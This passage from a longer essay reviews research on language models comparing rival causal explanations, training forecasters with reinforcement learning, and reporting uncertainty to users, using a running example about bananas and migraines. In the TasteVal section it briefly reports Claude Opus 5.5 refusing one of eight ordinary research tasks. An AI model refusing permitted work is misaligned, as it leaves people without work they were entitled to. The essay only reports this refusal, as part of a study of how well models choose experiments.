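The guarantee is also too strong. With n candidate graphs and an error rate of η, A-CBO is supposed to find the right one within log n / log((1 − η)/η) rounds, rounded up, with probability at least 1 − nηᵀ, where T is that number of rounds. For 100 graphs and an error rate of 1 percent, the formula gives two rounds and a 99 percent chance of success. But two yes-or-no answers have only four possible combinations, too few to distinguish 100 graphs. Even with perfect answers, that would take at least seven questions. The proof wrongly counts every question as evidence against every wrong graph, whereas Cheryl's banana question left the fork and the reversed chain tied. In the experiments, most models needed 8 to 12 rounds to settle on one of eight graphs, while the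 formula predicts one round.

Roy and Parbhoo's larger benchmark, with 7 to 24 variables, was meant to show that fine-tuning fails on larger graphs. On graphs with 21 to 24 variables, a fine-tuned RoBERTa model was right 35.1% of the time and A-CBO 79.8%. But every label in this test set is negative, so a program that always answered "no" would score 100%, and the benchmark can't show whether either method recognises a true causal claim. The fine-tuned model's low score shows only that it answered "yes" too often. The full dataset, which includes the training examples, has 46% positive labels at these sizes, so the change in the mix of labels may explain part of the decline.

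### Adding evidence in log-odds

Multiplying probabilities becomes addition on a logarithmic scale. The log-odds of a claim with probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), using natural logarithms, so an even chance is 0. An answer from an adviser who is right 80 percent of the time multiplies or divides the odds by 4, depending on whether it supports the claim, which adds 1.39 to the log-odds or subtracts 1.39 from them.

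*CauProphet* (Wu and Lu, 2026) uses this scale in an agent, a language model that can use tools and keep records between tasks. For each proposed causal relationship, CauProphet starts from log-odds of 0.25, 0.75 or 1.25, depending on the language model's confidence in it. It then adds a weight for each supporting finding and subtracts a weight for each contradicting finding. Each weight is 0.5, 1 or 2, for low, medium or high confidence.

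Suppose CauProphet assigns medium confidence to the claim that bananas cause Cheryl's migraines, which gives log-odds of 0.75, or a probability of 0.68. If a trial then contradicts the claim with high confidence, the log-odds fall to −1.25 and the probability to 0.22. Each past task can contribute only one finding to a relationship, so repeating a finding within a task can't raise the confidence.

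The language model decides whether a finding supports a claim and how strongly, but the arithmetic happens outside the model, using three fixed weights that Wu and Lu chose. A weight of 2 multiplies the odds by about 7, whether the finding comes from a large trial or from a persuasive news story that the model rated too highly.

Another problem with scoring relationships one at a time is that "bananas cause the deficiency" and "the deficiency makes her want a banana" could both end up above 50 percent, although neither the fork nor the chain contains both arrows. A component called Causal Scout deals with this by listing every combination of the proposed relationships that has no loops and fits the known order of events. Given the information that the deficiency comes before breakfast, it could rule out Cheryl's chain immediately. It checks the remaining graphs against any statistical tests,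 ranks them by confidence and simplicity, and suggests observations that would distinguish between them. However, it doesn't calculate a probability for each whole graph, and the language model makes the final choice.

In one of Wu and Lu's examples, a shopper wonders whether to buy a Labubu, a collectible toy, now that resale prices have fallen. Demand may be fading, or supply may be growing. CauProphet, running on Claude Opus 5.5, retrieved a stored note that a fall in price can't show whether demand or supply has changed. It then suggested that resale prices can fall even while unopened boxes sell out, because buyers open sealed boxes in search of rare figures and resell the ordinary ones. It advised the shopper to buy at 160 yuan or less and otherwise to wait a week or so. The shopper can use this threshold, but nothing in the example tests the suggested explanation.

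### Twenty-four forecasting questions

Wu and Lu also tested CauProphet against two standard agents, ReAct and OpenCode, on 24 forecasting questions by replaying the news from 29 December 2025 to 14 January 2026 in order. All three systems ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and updated their forecasts daily. In forecasts made before the events resolved, the answer CauProphet rated most likely was right 28.6% of the time, compared with 21.3% for ReAct and 22.0% for OpenCode.

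With 24 questions, a gain of 7.3 percentage points amounts to less than two questions. Each system made 171 forecasts before the events resolved, but daily forecasts on the same question are not independent, so the effective sample is much smaller than 171. On the day the events resolved, each of the three systems was right on 7 of the 24 questions (29.2%). CauProphet therefore reached some right answers earlier but did not end with more of them. It also had a better probability score than ReAct before resolution (0.080 against 0.049, where higher is better), but ReAct was slightly ahead by the last day.

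The forecasting test doesn't isolate the effect of weighing rival models, because CauProphet also began with knowledge stored from earlier tasks. A test in a simulated drone game comes closer to isolating it. Wu and Lu removed Causal Scout, the stored knowledge and the record of current beliefs, but kept the statistical tools. Average survival fell in all three scenarios, from 86% to 79%, from 80% to 70% and from 32% to 23%. However, each figure averages only three runs, and individual results often varied by more than the difference.

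### Hypotheses that a computer can run

A language model's answers are a weak substitute for measurements. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026), the language model writes each hypothesis as both a sentence and a short program. Running the program shows what the hypothesis predicts, and a Bayesian procedure compares those predictions with the data. Hypotheses with shorter descriptions get a higher prior probability. The language model also suggests experiments, and the procedure picks the one it expects to be most informative.

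Unlike A-CBO, this method can add hypotheses after each observation. The language model receives the new result and the current hypotheses, and proposes revisions. The procedure then drops improbable hypotheses and copies probable ones. If Cheryl's first list left out poor sleep, the model could still add it after evidence from the coin tosses had made the other explanations less likely.

The method keeps only a limited number of hypotheses, so it can still settle on one too early. In one task, the method is given numbers from an unknown category and predicts which others belong. After 30, 31 and 33, "numbers around 30" looks likely, and that guess continues to influence later predictions even after 24, 21, 36 and 39 suggest multiples of three. When 31 comes near the end instead, "multiples of three" dominates. Applying Bayes' rule to a complete list of hypotheses would give the same final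 result in either order. Piriyakulkij and colleagues want this order effect because they are modelling how people think, and people show it too. An engineer using the method for advice would want to remove it, for example by keeping more hypotheses or running the method on the evidence in several orders.

### Training a model to imitate Bayesian updating

A language model could also learn to do the weighing itself by imitating a program that does it correctly. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies models that Qiu and colleagues trained this way. The task is to recommend one of three flights to a user whose preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time are hidden. After each of five rounds, the model sees which flight the user preferred.

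One model learned from a Bayesian program's recommendations, including the wrong ones, and another learned from the flights users actually preferred. The first model chose the same flight as the program 84% of the time and the second 69%, compared with 33% for random guessing. A likely reason is that a user's preferred flight depends on preferences the evidence hasn't yet revealed, while the program's recommendation depends only on the evidence so far. Training examples for causal questions can likewise be labeled with either a Bayesian program's answers or the true causes. If half the patients with Cheryl's record have a deficiency, the true-cause labels will differ between patients with identical records.

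The model trained on the Bayesian program's recommendations also captured some of the program's uncertainty, although each training label was a single flight. The model's uncertainty about the three flights had a correlation of 0.61 with the program's, compared with 0.30 for the other model. When it chose wrongly, it gave the program's second choice an average probability of 52% and the program's last choice 17%. Changing the order of the evidence did not significantly affect its accuracy.

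Tsvilodub and colleagues then used simple linear readouts to find estimates of the user's preferences in the internal activity of both fine-tuned models. The Bayesian-trained model's estimates were closer to the program's. Transferring them into the other model made its choices more Bayesian, but still less so than the Bayesian-trained model's. A model can therefore contain useful estimates that its choices don't fully reflect.

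These results concern a user's tastes rather than a choice between causal models. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (Li, Chang and Garcia, 2026) includes a closer task, in which a device contains three hidden circuits with three inputs each. In each test, the model picks a circuit, sets its inputs and learns the output. After 18 of the 24 possible tests, it has to state all 24 outputs. Each possible wiring is a small causal model, and each test is an intervention.

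Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a teacher's sessions in the circuit task and two others. The teacher is a Bayesian program that chooses every test by expected information. Some student models copied only the teacher's actions, while others also wrote down the teacher's current probabilities before each action.

| Task | Before training | After training with written beliefs | Teacher |
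|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits: all 24 outputs right | 0% | 93% | 100% |
| Films: rank of the recommended film (0 is best) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Guessing a secret word: attempts needed | 32.0 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

Writing down the beliefs helped most when the final decision required a calculation, as in recommending a film. For circuits, the student that copied only actions already succeeded 92% of the time. Students also learned more from a teacher that chose informative questions than from one that asked at random. A 70-billion-parameter language model was a worse teacher than the Bayesian program.

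When Li and colleagues left one task out of training, the student showed little of the teacher's questioning strategy on that task. The student seems to have learned how to handle three familiar kinds of problem rather than a general method of weighing evidence. *Adaptive Domain Models* (2026) describes slightly better results from Qiu and colleagues' earlier work, in which updating improved in shopping tasks as well as in recommendations. Neither result shows that a model trained on circuits or flights would weigh Cheryl's fork and chain correctly.

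A philosophical objection would remain even if it did. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) discusses "Bayesian wind tunnels", controlled tests in which small models come close to the exact Bayesian prediction. Success in these tests is good evidence that a network can approximate the calculation, but it doesn't explain where the causal hypotheses come from. If a model considers only one possible cause, it will remain certain of that cause whatever the evidence, even if it updates perfectly.

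The outside calculation is therefore safer when a question's causal models can be expressed in a program, because it works the same way on every topic. Trained weighing is cheaper to run and doesn't need someone to formalise each problem, but a developer would have to test it separately on every kind of question.

### Which question the evidence bears on

The "no" answer to Cheryl's banana question was good evidence about bananas but not about supplements, so a model would be wrong to take it as a sign that supplements wouldn't work either.

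Kong and Li (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, built 49 pairs of questions to detect this mistake. Both questions in a pair have identically worded evidence. In one pair, two groups of schools had similar trends in sixth-grade mathematics before a new policy. This supports comparing their later sixth-grade results but is not evidence about ninth-grade results. For each question, the model labels the evidence as favourable, unfavourable, inconclusive or about a different question, and a pair counts as correct only if both labels are right.

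Qwen2.5-7B got 4 of the 49 pairs right when Kong and Li took its highest-scoring answer. Random guessing among four labels would get about 3. A simple linear readout of the model's internal activity, trained on 144 separate examples, got 21 right. Similar readouts got 21 for Qwen3-8B and 18 for Llama 3.1 8B. The information was partly present inside the models, as in the flight experiment, but Qwen2.5 hardly used it in its answers.

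Part of the difference comes from the readout's training on labelled examples. A classifier trained on the same examples, but given only Qwen2.5's scores for the four answers, got 8 pairs right. Kong and Li also had small models answer without a chain of thought, so a current reasoning model might do much better. Their method of pairing questions would still be a good test for one.

### Preferring simpler explanations

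When several explanations fit the evidence, the choice between them depends on their starting probabilities. People usually give simpler explanations a higher starting probability, a principle known as Occam's razor. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested whether language models do the same. They gave models facts about invented kinds of animals, with some rules missing, and asked for hypotheses to explain a set of observations.

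If Amy, Sally and Polly are all cats and all cute, "all cats are cute" explains all three observations. Stating separately that each cat is cute would also explain them, but less simply. Sun and Saparov separately scored whether a model's hypotheses explained all the observations and whether they matched the simplest set.

Models often found hypotheses that worked but were needlessly complicated. GPT-5.4 and o3, the strongest models tested, did better than older ones on both validity and simplicity. On the easiest problems, their hypotheses were nearly always valid but noticeably less often the simplest, and this gap persisted on harder problems. Fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3-4B, on similar examples raised its rate of finding the simplest hypotheses by 1.5 to 11 percentage points, with the smallest gain on the hardest problems.

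These hypotheses are rules about categories, so the test gives only indirect evidence about causal models. A strong preference for simplicity would be a mistake where causes combine, as in Chamberlin's lake basins or a patient with two diseases. Simplicity should affect the starting probabilities without preventing evidence from favouring a combination.

### How well a current model chooses experiments

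The strongest evidence about current models comes from AI research, where an experiment changes part of a training program and measures the result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose such experiments on eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting training data or modelling human preferences. The model under test only describes experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI system, the same in every run, writes and executes the code. This separates judgment about experiments from programming skill, which matters because poor choices of experiment had limited GPT-5-mini's performance in CausaLab.

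Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, with at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the baseline. Everyone had 40 hours on one graphics processor. The main measure is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the computing time the model needed. A ratio of 2 means the model reached that score in half the computing time.

Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models tested, had a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts. For the strongest models, the ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task for everyone barely changed its result.

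The tasks reward higher scores, and raising a score doesn't always require knowing why a change worked. Someone could improve a training program by trying many plausible settings without distinguishing between two explanations of the improvement. In about 540 final submissions from 18 models, Jaffe and Sherburn found many new combinations of known methods and some modified ones, but no entirely new component. The tasks also give quick, reliable feedback. In a smaller trial on four tasks, hiding the scoring method roughly halved the ratio for two older models, although the sample was too small to rule out chance.

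Writing down predictions seems to help. One version of the test made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The model often recorded a numerical prediction before seeing a result, and listed what would make it abandon an experiment. It was 1.38 times as efficient as in the ordinary version, but the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) is consistent with no improvement. A written prediction at least makes it harder to explain any outcome after the fact, as Platt complained his chemistry professor did.

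The models' main weakness was judging whether a result meant anything. In the records Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human researchers first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it was more likely to treat a lucky run as real evidence. This is the same error as trusting an adviser who is right 80 percent of the time as though she were right 99 percent of the time. If the coin makes Cheryl eat a banana one morning and no migraine follows, the probability of the fork should rise from 50 to 68 percent, so she still needs to toss the coin again the next day.

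## Training on forecasts of real events

Randomized experiments can settle some causal questions, but nobody can rerun an election or set interest rates at random. The outcome eventually provides a right answer, though, which makes forecasting a convenient task for reinforcement learning. A language model's training data doesn't cover events after its cutoff date, so a developer can take a question that has since resolved, supply only the news available beforehand, and score the model's probability against the outcome. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) calls this free supervision because nobody has to write or label an answer. The paper's training method improved one model's Brier score by 27%.

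Forecasting also benefits from considering several causes. A central bank might cut interest rates because inflation has faded or because unemployment has jumped, and a forecast based on only one of these causes will tend to underestimate the probability of a cut. Prompts that asked for competing views did not reliably improve forecasts, and CauProphet's gain was small, but training may still do better.

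### A forecast built from scenarios

The forecasting company Mantic made the most direct attempt, which it describes in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (March 2026). It trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on roughly 10,000 questions about whether an event will occur before a certain date.

Research agents gathered information on each question before training began. For a question about whether the United States would attack Venezuela before 2026, they would look for news of a military build-up in the Caribbean, statements by President Trump and information on the Venezuelan economy. Mantic stored a summary of the research for each question, and the model read that summary during training instead of doing its own searches.

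The model then reasons and uses a tool to forecast when the event will next happen. It chooses a number of components, each with its own spread of possible dates, and gives each a weight. It is instructed to use the components for different scenarios that could lead to the event. The probability that the event happens by the deadline is the weighted sum of its probabilities under each component. If one scenario has a weight of 0.3 and gives the event a 60 percent chance, and another has a weight of 0.7 and gives it a 10 percent chance, the forecast is 0.18 + 0.07 = 0.25.

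The Brier score of this combined probability determines the reward, and training compares eight attempts at each question, as in GRPO.

Mantic tested the model on questions from a 2025 tournament for AI forecasters run by Metaculus, a forecasting platform. On the platform's logarithmic scale, always answering 50 percent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro. This corresponds to a rise from about 65 to 69 percent in the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the true outcomes.

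That result may be inflated because the test questions come from the second quarter of 2025, while the training questions run to December 2025. Some of the stored research could therefore have mentioned events covered by the test questions, and Mantic describes no check for this.

Without the research and the scenario tool, training added only 3 points instead of 7, and the model never reached the 38.6 points that the untrained version had scored with both. Because Mantic removed both at once, this comparison can't show that the scenarios helped. The research alone might explain the difference, since a model can hardly learn to weigh news it hasn't read. A better test of the scenarios would keep the research and have the model state a single probability. Mantic also doesn't report whether the components represented different causes. A model could use two components for the same cause because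 they fit the likely dates better than one.

### Most frontier models add little to one another

An ensemble combines forecasts from several models, which helps if their errors differ. This is standard practice in tournaments. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that 86% of the winners in fall 2025 combined several forecasts.

The best combination of five forecasts that Mantic found used two from its trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Mantic then removed each model in turn and found the best combination of the rest. Thinking Machines reports that removing Grok 4 worsened the score most, followed by removing the trained model, while the others could be replaced with little or no harm to the score. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar predictions that combining them helped little. Mantic seems to have chosen the weights using the test questions, so the ensemble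 would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

Models trained with different rewards may also make different kinds of errors. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compares copies of gpt-oss-120b trained with five proper scoring rules. The copies trained on the Brier and logarithmic scores had almost the same Brier score, 0.1648 and 0.1653, compared with 0.1861 for the untrained model. But a statistical breakdown of their errors suggested that the Brier-trained copy made better use of relevant information, while the log-trained copy had less random variation. Such models might complement each other in an ensemble, but the study did not test this.

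All of these comparisons are between probabilities. Two models that both answer 0.38 count as duplicates even if they disagree completely about the causes.

### Two stories with the same score

Suppose two attempts at the interest-rate question use the same three scenarios with the same weights. One assumes the bank responds mainly to inflation, and the other assumes it responds mainly to unemployment.

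| Scenario | Weight | Chance of a cut, inflation account | Chance of a cut, jobs account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation fades | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Unemployment jumps | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Little changes | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Combined forecast | | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The first total is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1, and the second is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2. Both equal 0.38, so both attempts have a Brier score of 0.384 if the bank cuts rates and 0.144 if it doesn't. Because they earn the same reward either way, training on this question doesn't favor either account, even though the two have opposite implications for someone who has just read that unemployment is soaring.

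An attempt with the wrong causal story can even earn the highest reward. A third attempt might use the inflation account with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, for a forecast of 0.47. If unemployment then jumps and the bank cuts rates because of it, this attempt gets the best score of the three, 0.281, although it gave the most weight to a scenario that didn't happen and misjudged how the bank would respond to the one that did.

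More questions help only if the two accounts give different totals on some of them. A developer can choose questions for which they do.

### Questions that separate the stories

One way is to score the same event on several dates. If unemployment jumps in March, the weights in both attempts should change, perhaps to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The forecast is then 0.23 from the inflation account and 0.68 from the jobs account. If the bank then cuts rates, their Brier scores are 0.59 and 0.10.

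*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model this way on 1,028 events and 3,965 dated forecasts. On each date the model searched the news published so far and gave a new forecast, which the researchers scored against the final outcome. On new questions with two or more possible answers, its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. Spreading probability evenly over the answers scores 0.771. Training on several dates consistently worked better than training on one.

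However, the method doesn't require the model to keep the same causal explanation from one date to the next. In one version, the model starts over on each date, so it could blame inflation in February and unemployment in March. In another, it keeps a notebook across dates, but the reward for each date still depends only on that date's forecast.

Mantic's model already describes a range of possible dates, so a less resource-intensive option would be to score its forecast at several deadlines instead of one. This would test more of what the model wrote, but it wouldn't distinguish between two accounts that predict the same timing.

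Conditional questions directly test where the two accounts differ. For the question "If unemployment passes 5 percent by March, will the bank cut rates by July?", the inflation account gives a probability of 0.2 and the jobs account gives 0.8. If the true probability is 0.8, their expected Brier scores are 0.52 and 0.16, respectively. A conditional question can be scored only if its condition is met, so a developer might have to discard most of them.

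Even then, a condition that arises naturally is an observation, not an intervention, so no number of conditional questions about Cheryl's ordinary mornings would distinguish her chain from her fork. That would require questions about randomised trials or other interventions.

A developer can also score forecasts of events that should happen before the final outcome. Whether unemployment passes 5 percent by March tests the weights more directly than the final outcome does. The two accounts in the table share their weights, so telling them apart requires an event that follows from how the bank makes decisions. If the bank responds to jobs, its officials should talk about unemployment in their spring speeches.

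*WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) shows that a correct forecast is little evidence that a model identified the events that led to the outcome. The researchers had models draw a graph of the events that would lead to an outcome, then measured what share of the five most important events, judged in hindsight, appeared in it. Without news search, the graphs behind correct forecasts contained 5.1% of these events and those behind wrong forecasts 4.7%. With search, the figures were 10.8% and 8.0%. The measure is strict, and it is noisy because a language model compiled the events and human reviewers accepted only 68% of the ones they checked.

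This count would make a poor reward, because a sound forecast includes scenarios that might not happen and the count gives no credit for those. It would be better to ask the model for a probability for each intermediate event and compute the reward from those probabilities with a proper scoring rule.

### Training on one probability or one answer

An earlier experiment used no scenarios. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to read news headlines and give one probability, with the Brier score as its reward. They used 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and later added 100,000 generated by a language model. The model saw each question only once, in date order, because repeated passes taught it what had already happened.

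Combining seven of the trained model's forecasts gave a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1. Polymarket's prices scored 0.151. This result can't be compared with Mantic's because the tests differ too much, but it shows that a small model can match a frontier model of its time without setting out scenarios. Mantic's similar success is therefore only weak evidence that the scenarios were necessary.

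Turtel and colleagues also found a serious flaw in standard GRPO, which takes the difference between each attempt's reward and the group average, then divides it by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose an event has a 90 percent chance of happening, and one attempt forecasts 0.9 while the other forecasts 1. The forecast of 1 earns 0.01 more reward if the event happens and 0.19 less if it doesn't, so the forecast of 0.9 earns more on average. But in a group of two, dividing by the spread turns the higher reward into +1 and the lower into −1, however large the gap between them. The forecast of 1 then gets +1 nine times out of ten and −1 the other time, so training favours certainty.

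In their experiment, 39.3% of the forecasts from standard GRPO were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) traced the same overconfidence to the division. Mantic leaves it out, as do Ye and colleagues.

Another weakness of yes-or-no questions is that a model with bad reasoning can often guess right. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, instead ask questions such as who will become Ukraine's next prime minister, so the model has to think of the possibilities itself. Language models turned about 248,000 news articles into some 52,000 questions and removed hints from them, because more than 40% of the questions selected at one stage contained the answer, and training on unedited questions made the model worse.

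OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model, gives one answer and a probability. When trained with the RLCR reward, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples. Under that reward, an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01 on average, while "Unknown" earns 0. The researchers therefore added one point for a correct answer, which raises the average to 0.11. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy improved without loss of calibration. On 302 new questions, OpenForecaster had a better Brier-type score than gpt-oss-120b without this training.

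The extra point encourages the model to guess when it is unsure, but the best guess is still the single most likely name. The reward also does not depend on why the model expects that person to get the job.

### When luck rewrites the reasoning

A single outcome is a noisy measure of a forecast's quality. Suppose a football team in a certain position wins 70 percent of the time. A forecast of 0.8 is worse than 0.7, but it gets a better Brier score whenever the team wins. On average, its score is only 0.01 worse, while the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation across games of about 0.09.

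*Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, Reddy and Chopra, 2026) studied this problem with American football. After each play, a 7-billion-parameter model estimated the chance that the team with the ball would win. Rewarding the model according to the result of the game made its probabilities less reliable and its written reasoning incoherent. Reinforcement learning normally changes the probability of every token in an attempt, so a lucky forecast can reinforce whatever argument came before it.

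The researchers replaced the single result with the share of past games that teams had won from a similar position. In the example above, the target becomes 0.7 every time, so the better forecast always gets the better score. They also stopped the reward from changing the reasoning, either by having the model answer without a chain of thought or by masking the reasoning so that training adjusted only the final forecast. The version that answered directly became as well calibrated as the betting market. Masking kept the reasoning coherent, and the forecast still followed from it.

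Outcome rewards can be less harmful than this. They improved calibration in the 14-billion-parameter model, although some versions of it also produced gibberish, including sentences that switched between English and Chinese. Football may be an unusually hard case because every play in a game shares one result.

Both fixes have drawbacks for anyone who wants rival explanations. The first needs many comparable past cases, which exist for football positions but not for an American attack on Venezuela. The second keeps both good and bad lessons from affecting the reasoning, so a model that never considers a second cause won't learn to.

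Another approach is to reward the reasoning without looking at the outcome. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, examined 150 forecasts on 30 Polymarket questions and found that those with reasoning errors were right about as often as those without. They then trained a 35-billion-parameter model using another language model as the judge. The forecasting model pauses during its research to record its evidence and current probabilities, and the judge scores each stretch of work on 15 criteria. The reward is −1 for fabricated evidence or another serious error.

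One criterion appears to be whether the model considered competing scenarios, so this method comes closest of these to rewarding rival explanations directly. On 126 new questions, the model's Brier score improved from 0.162 before reinforcement learning to 0.147 after it, while the market scored 0.134. But the criterion on competing scenarios accounts for only about a fifteenth of the reward, and Chai and colleagues did not test its effect separately. The judge is also given only the text, so a model could meet this criterion by mentioning a second scenario that has no effect on the forecast.

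## Reporting the disagreement to the reader

Cheryl sees only a chatbot's reply, so a second explanation helps her only if the reply makes clear how seriously to take it and what to do about it. A useful report on a causal question lists the explanations that still fit the evidence, gives the evidence for and against each, and assigns them probabilities or at least ranks them. It also covers what each explanation would mean for the reader's decision and which observation would distinguish them.

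### Two replies to Cheryl

Suppose Cheryl gives a chatbot her record of bananas, deficiencies and migraines, adds that one migraine is as bad as twenty bananas are good, and asks whether to give up bananas. A good reply might be:

> Bananas probably aren't causing your migraines, but whether to give them up is a close decision. I think there's about an 80 percent chance that a potassium deficiency gives you migraines and also makes you want bananas, and a 10 percent chance that bananas cause the deficiency. Your record fits both explanations equally well, but the second is less likely because bananas contain potassium. The other 10 percent is for causes I haven't thought of. You mind migraines so much that even a 10 percent risk makes giving up bananas about as good a choice as eating them. Before you decide, you could toss a coin every morning for a month to choose whether to eat one. If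 bananas are to blame, you could expect about ten migraines on 15 banana days and two on 15 days without. If they aren't, you could expect about four in each group.

A poor reply might be:

> Some people find that foods such as bananas trigger their migraines, while others point to low potassium, poor sleep, stress or dehydration. The evidence is mixed. You could keep a diary of what you eat, and speak to a doctor if you're worried.

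The poor reply lists five causes and the good one only two, but Cheryl can't tell from the longer list which to believe. The diary won't help either, because it would only record more ordinary days.

The probabilities in the good reply are illustrative, but they show why it should include the less likely explanation. If bananas are harmless, eating one leaves Cheryl better off by 1 unit. If they cause her migraines, it leaves her worse off by about 9.6. With a 10 percent chance that they do, the average is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9.6 = −0.06, which is almost a tie. A reply that mentioned only the deficiency would have advised her to keep eating them, without showing how close the decision was. The 10 percent for unknown causes also matters, because models tend to make the confidences on a list add up to one, which leaves no room for causes that aren't listed.

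In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) asked them to express uncertainty in everyday phrases such as "I think" or "It might be", and to avoid percentages unless a user or developer explicitly requested them. That suits most conversations, but it wouldn't help Cheryl, because "unlikely" could mean 5 percent or 15, and her best choice changes at about 9 percent. A chatbot that can't defend a precise figure could instead advise her to stop eating bananas if she thinks there is more than one chance in eleven that they are the cause.

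### False balance

Giving two explanations equal space can suggest that they are equally likely. Suppose the chance that bananas are to blame is 5 percent, but a reply presents the question as a toss-up. If Cheryl takes that to mean 50 percent, she will give up bananas when she should have kept eating them. The expected Brier score of her belief also worsens, from 0.05 to 0.25.

Under the 2025 Model Spec, a model should divide its attention between views according to "their level of acceptance and evidential support", and it should answer plainly where there is no valid opposing view. For example, if a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the model should reply "Yes, of course they should!" and not call the question complex.

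A popular causal explanation, such as a belief about trigger foods, can have little data behind it. On factual questions, OpenAI tells models to emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support, and that is the right rule for causal questions too. The space a reply gives an explanation is a crude signal of how likely it is, because an unlikely explanation may need more sentences if the reader has never heard of it. The reply should therefore state each explanation's weight.

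### Hedging that leaves the reader no wiser

A model can guard against error by hedging every answer. The 2025 Model Spec discourages this by ranking outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

When to hedge also depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before, which that order doesn't specify. Suppose the five outcomes earn 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns 4p on average if the model states it confidently and 1 + 2p if it hedges, while silence earns 2. Confidence earns the most when p is above 0.5 and silence earns the most when p is below 0.5, so hedging is never the best choice. If a confident wrong answer loses 4 points instead of earning 0, hedging becomes the best choice for any p between 0.5 and 0.83. A developer who wants honest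 hedges therefore has to penalize confident errors heavily.

The ranking also fits poorly with a reply that spreads probability over several explanations, because such a reply isn't simply right or wrong. A proper scoring rule suits it better.

A good hedge identifies what the doubt is about. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model fails to solve a hard mathematics problem. Replying that the question is too hard and confidently giving a wrong solution both count as violations. Giving the wrong answer while naming the assumption it rests on is only a minor fault, since the user then knows which step to check. Similarly, if a model tells Cheryl only that "the evidence is mixed", she has nothing to check. Saying "your record fits both explanations equally well" would let her know that she needs a different kind of evidence.

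Readers may still misread a well-written hedge. Some may treat 10 percent as zero, and others may take any doubt to mean that the chatbot knows nothing. Researchers could test this by showing people one of the two replies above at random, then asking how likely bananas are to be the cause, what they would eat tomorrow and what they would check next. The test shouldn't rely on how much people like the reply, because they may prefer a confident wrong answer to either one.

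### Longer replies and invented alternatives

Reporting several explanations takes more words, and a reader in a hurry may stop before the important part, so a good reply begins with its conclusion. When the side effects of a model's advice take a lot of explaining, OpenAI recommends summarizing the main points first and giving a fuller account on request. The same approach works for causal explanations. Cheryl's reply could shrink to one sentence: "It's probably a potassium deficiency and not the bananas, but there's enough doubt that I'd let coin flips decide whether you have bananas at breakfast for a month."

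A reply can also combine explanations in one sentence when they lead to the same action. Bananas are harmless whether the cause is a deficiency or poor sleep, so a reply about breakfast can group the two. If Cheryl were asking about potassium supplements, the reply would have to separate them.

A demand for alternatives encourages a model to make some up. The models that diagnosed faults in cloud systems padded their lists to reach the required three, and GPT-5.6 often diagnosed two diseases in patients who had one. A prompt or a reward should never set a minimum number of explanations. Each explanation should have to account for the evidence and predict something that its rivals don't. "Stress" fails this test in the poor reply because it doesn't explain why the migraines come on banana days. It would pass if stress also made Cheryl eat bananas, and her migraines should then follow stressful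 days however the coin lands. A fluent model can invent a mechanism like that for almost anything, so a plausible mechanism should be enough to list an explanation but not to give it a high probability.

### When one explanation is enough

Suppose an alternative explanation has probability p. Acting on the leading explanation gains the reader G if that explanation is right and loses her L if the alternative is right, compared in each case with acting on the alternative. Acting on the leading explanation is then the better choice if

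p < G / (G + L).

For Cheryl, G is 1 and L is about 9.6, so the threshold is about 9 percent. If a migraine were only as bad as two bananas are good, L would be about 0.06 and the threshold would rise to 94 percent. She should then keep eating bananas unless she is almost certain they cause her migraines. A fixed cut-off, such as leaving out every explanation below 10 percent, would be too high for some readers and too low for others.

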